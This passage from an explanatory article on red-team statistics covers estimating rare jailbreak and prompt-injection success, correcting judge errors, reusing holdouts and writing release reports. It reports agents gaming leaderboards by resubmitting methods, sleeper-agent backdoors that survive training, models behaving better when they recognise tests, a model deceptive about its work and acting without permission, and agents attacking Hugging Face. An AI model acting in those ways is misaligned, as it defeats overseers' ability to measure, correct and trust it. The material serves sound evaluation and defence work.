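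The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective request would succeed more than half the time.

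The total risk across all requests can be high even if each request rarely causes a failure. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, 500,000 requests have a more than 99% chance of causing at least one. When Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from 1,000 requests, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

They tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many requests as the sample contained, and nobody in their tests adapted the requests to the model's replies. The sample and the larger set also came from the same source. The method could therefore forecast what would happen if the company's generator wrote 100,000 more prompts for the same families. If the ten highest scores all came from one family, the forecast would mostly describe that family.

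### Measuring rare responses to a single prompt

The first step of the forecast is expensive when harmful responses are rare. Angell and colleagues make it cheaper with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a less safe version, collect responses from that version, and then correct for how much more likely it was to produce them. For a prompt *c* and *k* responses *x*₁ to *xₖ*, the estimate is

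$$\hat{P}(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *p* is the probability of a response under the original model, *q* is its probability under the altered one, and *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original model is 200 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 0.02%. In 1,000 responses from the original model, the company would most likely have seen no harmful ones.

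In their tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling using one-twentieth to one-tenth as many responses. It could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 responses.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them more often. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training the copy is counted. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were accurate to within a factor of about 16.

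Those figures come from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and from events that are easy to verify, such as whether a particular token appears. It is not yet known whether the method works as well for harmful actions by a large agent. Both methods can also give an estimate that is far too low if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original model does, because the sample may then miss that kind of failure.

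Both also measure the risk of one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is little evidence that another wording is low-risk. They also show that estimates for a set of requests can predict average and worst-case risk on unseen requests, but an attacker may use requests from outside that set.

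### Strategies that appear only once

When a search finds many successful attacks, the company may want to know how many strategies it has still missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, uses the number of strategies that appear exactly once:

$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of successful attacks and *f*₁ is the number of strategies seen only once. If the search finds 200 successful attacks and 12 strategies appear only once, the estimate is 12/200, so about 6% of further successes from the same search should use a strategy not yet seen.

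The reasoning is that each of those 12 attacks would have revealed a new strategy if the company had found the other 199 attacks first. If almost every strategy has turned up several times, further searching will probably find few new ones.

The meaning of the result depends on the choice of *n*. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) divides the number of interesting items seen once by the number of all draws, including the uninteresting ones. If the company's 200 successes took 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt both succeeds and uses a new strategy is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. When a search finds no successes, as with the 600 prompts, the estimate is undefined if *n* counts successes and zero if it counts attempts, so the company has to use the upper bounds above.

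Software testers already use the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find crashes. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each path that an input can take through a program as a species. If no input has exposed an error so far, any input that does must belong to an undiscovered species. The estimate therefore gives an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

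This limit applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and it assumes that the chance of finding each species stays roughly constant. Many fuzzers break that assumption by concentrating on inputs similar to those that led to something new. In one of Böhme's examples, the forecast after 10 minutes was that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the code by minute 15. It had reached 83.3% by then, because it had suddenly got into a new part of the program. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) mentions later research in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs.

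An automated attacker that learns from its successes creates the same problem. While it keeps using one effective strategy, it tries few others, so the estimate would be low just before it switched to a new one.

The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides attacks into strategies. If it counts all forged documents as one strategy, few strategies will appear only once. If it counts each kind separately, *f*₁ might be 60 instead of 12, and the estimate would rise to 30%. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises this objection to a related method from ecology, in which researchers catch two samples of fish and count how many fish appear in both. With software, it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the samples are not independent.

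Small samples add further uncertainty. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/*n*. For *n* = 200 successes, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 6% estimate.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. It also addresses the risk that a developer may keep testing and stop as soon as the bound looks good, a problem that affects every bound in this section. A standard 95% bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it can fail more than 5% of the time under repeated checking. The paper's upper bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method works because the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as the developer records more kinds.

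Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions of ordinary use of coding agents, with no attackers. A language model had described the failures in these sessions, and a program had grouped them into 538 categories. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. It requires sessions that represent how people will use the released agent, or a known way to correct for any difference. Red teamers could use the method for attacks from a fixed generator, but an attacker who changes strategy in response to the model would violate the method's assumptions.

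### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss successful attacks or flag failed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the success rate that a developer should expect to measure:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\,\alpha+\text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. If the true rate is 2%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and flags 30% of failures gives a measured success rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.3 × 98%, or 31.2%. In a test with 600 prompts, it would flag about 187, of which about 11 would be real successes.

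If the company knows both error rates, it can reverse the calculation:

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The estimated true success rate is (31.2% − 30%) / (90% − 30%), or 2%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. With the same measurement, a false positive rate of 28% would imply a true success rate of 5.2%, and one of 31% would imply 0.3%. Estimating a false positive rate of about 30% from 400 human-labelled failures gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, which is too large to tell these cases apart.

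With such a poor judge, the company would do better to have people check all 187 flagged responses to remove the false successes, and a random sample of the others to estimate how many real successes the judge missed.

Missed successes also raise the upper bound on the attack success rate when the judge flags nothing. If the judge catches only half of all successful attacks, zero flagged responses in 600 prompts gives an upper bound of about 1% instead of 0.5%, even when the prompts are independent.

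Li and colleagues combine a cheap judge with trusted labels for a random sample of the sessions. In their tests, this reduced the average number of trusted labels needed to reach the 10% target from 3,045 to 896. But the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045, because the judge's errors made each session less informative. The method makes sense when human review costs much more than running the agent.

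### Comparing two success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately.

They found that a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B violated the first condition. One attack scored 89% and the other, a suffix search, scored 31%. But the first attack's result for each goal was selected from 392 responses, while the second's came from a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per response gives at least one success about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more effective.

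Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing any attack that makes many attempts with plain repetition of the original request. When they sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition.

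Test prompts can also make a rate inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed the 160 requests, which were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten about political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would appear highly vulnerable, although most of its answers might be harmless.

Two rates measured with the same judge may still not be comparable, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports 60% for the first and 46% for the second because it makes more false positives on the first and misses more successes on the second.

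Retraining could easily change the judge's error rates. Suppose the company's old model refused in one line, while the new one explains the danger and then completes the user's legitimate task. A judge that often mistakes long replies for compliance would make the new model look worse than it is. The company should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, and for each attack family if it has enough labels.

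### Whether to report a number

None of these methods gives the probability of an attack unlike any in the sample. They all depend on some connection between the tested attacks and future ones, such as a shared generator or a random draw from the same list. Li and colleagues write that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, the problem "would be hopeless", because past results would carry no information about future ones. Shi and colleagues thought that nobody could quantify Gemini's protection against unknown attacks.

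The main argument against publishing a risk figure is that readers may forget its conditions. The company's test produced bounds of 0.5% and 39% from the same 600 results, and readers may remember only the smaller one. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* concludes, for similar reasons, that fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about what remains undiscovered. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red teaming isn't meant to measure anything. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, even if the testers can't say how common it is.

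The company still has to make decisions about the model, with or without a figure. Yang and colleagues argue that developers need quantitative estimates to decide whether a risk is tolerable and where to put human oversight. Calculating a bound also shows which further tests would be most useful, which in this case means looking for more families instead of writing more prompts for the same six.

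The strongest case is for reporting lower bounds. If testers find an email that works in 5% of new conversations, an attacker who finds the same email can expect about the same success, whatever other attacks exist. An upper bound needs much stronger assumptions because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. The company should publish both with their conditions, put the bound for new families next to the bound for new prompts, and state separately that it has no estimate for new kinds of attack. If it added a guess for those attacks to the measured rate, readers couldn't tell which part of the total came from evidence.

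## Retraining again and deciding whether to release

A successful held-out attack reveals a weakness for the developer to fix. Training on the attack usually fixes the weakness, but the attack can then no longer be used to measure how the model handles attacks it has not seen, so the developer has to replace it with new ones.

In the earlier example, the hypothetical company's six held-out families succeeded 21% of the time on average against the retrained email assistant. Suppose the company moves the two strongest, at 40% and 50%, into training. The remaining four average 9%, so the company could report a fall from 21% to 9% before it had changed the model. To avoid this, it should draw two replacements at random from a list of families it has not trained on.

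The two spent families can still join a regression suite, a collection of old attacks that the company reruns on every new version to check that earlier fixes still work. If the company writes fresh variants for training and keeps the original prompts out, the originals can also test whether the model resists new wording of attacks from a family it has trained on.

### Ways to keep some attacks unseen

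The simplest protection is to seal off a reserve of attack families that nobody runs against any model until the team has chosen its final candidate. A reserve gives one clean result, but it leaves fewer families for the ordinary test. If the company sealed three of its six families and none of those three succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new family works would be 63%, compared with 39% if all six were tested and none succeeded. Reserves also go out of date as new tools and attack strategies appear.

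Rotation uses up the held-out attack families gradually over several releases. A company with 12 families in reserve could test the model on three at each release, train on those three afterwards and add three newly discovered ones to the reserve. This works only while researchers keep finding three new families per release.

Outside testers can use attacks that the developer has never seen. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The groups receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints and training data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,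 OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. The delay protects users, but a tester who hands over every successful attack has none left to check the fix. The tester can instead disclose a few examples of each weakness and keep the rest for the retest.

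### The reusable holdout

A developer can also reuse a test set while limiting what each use reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout for this purpose. They had data analysis in mind, but it could work as follows for attacks:

1. The company divides its test prompts into an open set, which the engineers can study, and a sealed set, which only a program can read.
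2. The engineers submit a model, and the program measures the attack success rate on both sets.
3. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 percentage point plus some random noise, the program returns the open set's rate. The engineers learn only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the rates differ by more, the program returns the sealed set's rate with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
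5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise prevents the engineers from working out how individual sealed prompts affect the result. Without it, they could make many small changes to the model and keep whichever ones happened to improve the score. Dwork and colleagues prove that the sealed set stays reliable if it contains enough prompts:

$$n\ge\max\left\{\frac{2B}{\sigma\tau},\;\frac{\ln(6/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right\}$$

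Here *n* is the number of sealed prompts, *B* is the budget and σ is the scale of the noise. For each model submitted, the sealed set's success rate has at most a β chance of differing from the true rate by τ or more. With *B* = 5, σ = 1 percentage point, τ = 10 percentage points and β = 5%, the proof requires 10,000 sealed prompts, but the company has 600.

The proof also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, but the company deliberately chose held-out families that differ from its training families. If it used the training attacks as the open set, the gap between 3% and 21% would exceed the threshold at nearly every query and soon exhaust the budget. Drawing both sets from the same families would solve this, but the procedure would then detect only overfitting to particular prompts and give no information about new families.

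The number of queries that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, but only if few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number that do can grow only with the square of the set's size. It proposes an alternative that suits a team that explores freely on open data and consults the sealed data only to confirm a result before publication.

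A small company may do better to keep the answers short, another idea from Dwork and colleagues. If the earlier answers contain *k* bits in total, there are at most 2ᵏ sets of answers the engineers could have seen, so the chance of a misleading result on the next test is at most 2ᵏ times the chance on a fresh test. Three answers of "pass" or "fail" raise it at most eightfold, while three detailed reports could raise it far more. This limit holds even if the prompts are not independent, but the chance of a misleading result on a fresh test still depends on how the company sampled them.

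### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

A training run produces many checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. Suppose the company has 20, each with a true attack success rate of 5%. It tests each on 200 prompts, with independent errors, and keeps the one with the lowest score. If *F*(*k*) is the chance that a single checkpoint shows *k* or fewer successful attacks, the chance that the best of the 20 does so is

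$$P(\text{best}\le k)=1-\big(1-F(k)\big)^{20}$$

A single checkpoint has a 2.6% chance of allowing four or fewer successful attacks, a score of 2% or lower, while the best of 20 has a 41% chance. The best checkpoint allows 4.7 successful attacks on average, or about 2.4%, so the company would report less than half the true rate even though all 20 checkpoints are equally vulnerable.

A pass mark doesn't remove the problem. If the company had promised to release any checkpoint that scored 2% or lower, it would have a 41% chance of releasing one by luck. Using more prompts helps. With 2,000 for each checkpoint, the best score would average about 4.1%. The surest remedy is to retest the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it, where its expected score is 5%.

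Real checkpoints are usually tested on the same prompts and share many weaknesses, so their scores rise and fall together and the bias is smaller than in this example. Some checkpoints really are better than others, but only a retest can show how much of the winner's lead was luck.

### An automated search for fixes

The bias grows when software can try hundreds of fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for fixes to ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small open model. The researchers separated their tests into three layers.

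| Test | Use during the search | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks per failure | The agents saw the scores but not the test examples | Ranking the methods |
| One hidden benchmark per failure | None | Picking one of the leading methods for further tests |
| Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model | None | Final test |

Chen and colleagues state that the hidden benchmark became a validation set once they had used it to pick a method. They selected nothing on Petri, so it was the real test. The chosen methods did better there than the untrained models on almost every failure. They also report how the method with the best score on the public benchmarks did on the hidden one, a comparison free of this selection. That method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.

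Their results on larger models are less independent. They applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large and tested these models on the same hidden benchmark they had used to choose the methods, so some of the good scores could reflect luck with those particular questions.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the search was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the best attempt might score lower in a fresh audit.

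The agents also exploited selection bias. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no attempt to copy a benchmark's format or mislead the reviewer did. Averaging repeated scores of the same method would remove the reward for resubmitting it.

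The ten failures all have established benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues accept that nobody can run this kind of search against a failure without one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that an automated programme can produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Hidden tests catch a method that fits the visible benchmarks too closely, but not an error that the hidden tests share.

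### Side effects to check after every round

Retraining can make a model refuse harmless requests, get worse at ordinary tasks or become vulnerable again to old attacks, so the company should measure all three after every round.

Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's. Such a rule can miss large losses when the tests have few questions. On a 200-question test, for example, a model could drop from 70% to 57% correct and still pass, because the two intervals would overlap slightly. A company should decide how large a loss it would accept and then use enough questions to detect it.

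Small losses also add up. If the company lets the task completion rate fall by 2 percentage points in each round, it could fall by 10 points over five rounds, although no version would look much worse than the one before. The company should therefore compare each new model with the first release as well as with its predecessor.

The regression suite, which covers old attacks, produces false alarms. With 30 old attack families and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, there is a 79% chance that at least one will wrongly appear to have returned, if the errors are independent. The company should repeat a worrying result on fresh prompts from that family before retraining.

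A fix for one failure can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together and rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of them. They also rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks, so a company that later teaches its assistant a new skill should repeat the attack tests even if it does not change the safety data.

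### When the failure comes from the model

The failures discussed so far start with an outside attacker, but a model can also have a harmful tendency of its own, such as hiding its mistakes from users. Developers can collect examples of this behaviour and train against them in the same way, but the result is harder to test because the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training or tests.

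In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

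For example, suppose an assistant secretly forwards files whenever an email contains the project code Q7, and sometimes when it contains a similar code. Testers who don't know about Q7 discover that Q8 triggers the forwarding, and they train the model to ignore Q8. The model may then stop secretly forwarding files altogether, or it may learn to do so only for Q7. Either way, it gets a perfect score on new tests that use Q8, Q9 and other codes but not Q7. In the second case, the remaining weakness is harder to find than it was before the training.

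Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers on purpose, so their experiment shows that retraining can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often creates one. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, where outsiders supply the trigger and testers can try many variations of it. Another method, consistency training, can entrench misalignment that a model already has, according to a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani that Chen and colleagues cite. It uses the model's own replies as the standard, so it can reinforce bad replies as well as good ones.

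In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against covert misbehaviour and tested them on unseen scenarios. They cautioned that a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being evaluated. New scenarios don't solve this problem if the model can tell that they are also tests.

One partial remedy is to report results separately for scenarios where the model's reasoning mentions that this may be a test and scenarios where it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 scenarios, or 2%. Its reasoning mentions a possible test in 600 of the scenarios, and it misbehaves in three of those, or 0.5%. It misbehaves in 17 of the other 400, or 4.25%. The higher figure is probably the better guide to real use. But the two groups of scenarios may differ in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

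OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that block further progress, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. It also recommends hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

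Apollo's assessment under the November 2026 agreement takes a similar approach. A team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can elicit it, whether it has happened during internal use at OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence from internal use is especially valuable because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to suspect a test.

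### Setting the release thresholds

The company should write down its thresholds before it sees the final results, so that a disappointing result doesn't influence them. The thresholds should depend on how much damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this principle to a model's capabilities. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and during development as well if the model could open up entirely new routes.

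The test must also be large enough for a model to be able to meet the threshold. Six held-out families are too few to bring the upper bound for a new family below 10%, so a rule that required this would block even a model that resisted every attack. The company can either test more families or set its threshold only for the families it already has.

A new model can also fail because it behaves worse than the old one. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead with tasks without the user's permission. OpenAI hopes to continue training from the same base model. If it uses these tests to guide that training, it will need new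 ones to evaluate the next candidate.

### Counting other safeguards separately

Products usually surround a model with other protections, such as filters, permission limits or requests for user confirmation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several such layers and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI says that an incident in July, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, showed why developers should not rely only on sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated computer environment.

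Multiplying the attack success rates for separate layers gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose 20% of attacks get past the email assistant and a filter lets through 10%. If the two fail independently, 2% of attacks will get past both. But if every attack that gets past the filter also works on the assistant, the combined rate is 10%. The company therefore has to measure the combined rate by attacking the whole system.

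It should still report the result for the model alone. A good combined score could come almost entirely from the filter, as Gemini's did from a warning in the prompt, and another team might later use the model without the filter. Separate results also show whether the retraining improved the model enough to be worth doing.

### What the release report should contain

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI models are harder to analyse as rigorously. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour.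 The Indian Express notes that they apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they are a model for a release report but do not set release criteria.

Several of the operational rules would also work well for adversarial retraining. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate data or grade answers. Adversarial retraining needs this record because a faulty attack generator or judge can affect every later version of the model.

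The hypothetical company could fit its report on one page. The entries below are invented, and the attack results come from its first round of retraining.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fix | Retraining on ten families of prompt injection |
| Threat model | An outsider emails the user to get a private file forwarded and cannot see the model's parameters |
| Use of the held-out suite | Opened once, after the team had chosen the final checkpoint |
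| Judge | A program that checks whether the file was sent |
| Training attacks | 62% succeeded before, 3% after |
| Held-out attacks | 55% before, 21% after; from 2% to 50% by family |
| Adaptive attacks | 80% before, 58% after, with 2,000 queries for each search |
| Unknown attacks | Average for similar new families between almost 0% and 42%; no estimate for new kinds of attack |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% before, 3% after |
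| Ordinary tasks completed | 91% before, 90% after |
| Old attacks | None returned |
| Whole system | 6% of adaptive attacks succeed when the user must confirm before a file is sent |
| Thresholds, set before testing | For forwarding without confirmation: held-out attacks at most 5%, adaptive attacks at most 10%. For forwarding with confirmation: adaptive attacks at most 10% |
| Decision | Release with confirmation required |
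| Next round | Train on the two strongest held-out families and draw two new ones |
| Reviewers | Names, votes and any objections |

The assistant fails both thresholds for sending files without confirmation, so the company does not allow it to do so. All three sets of attacks succeed more often against the old model, and the retraining has had little effect on ordinary work, so the company releases the new version with the confirmation step. The 6% depends on how carefully users read each request before they approve it, so the company should also monitor how often they approve suspicious ones.
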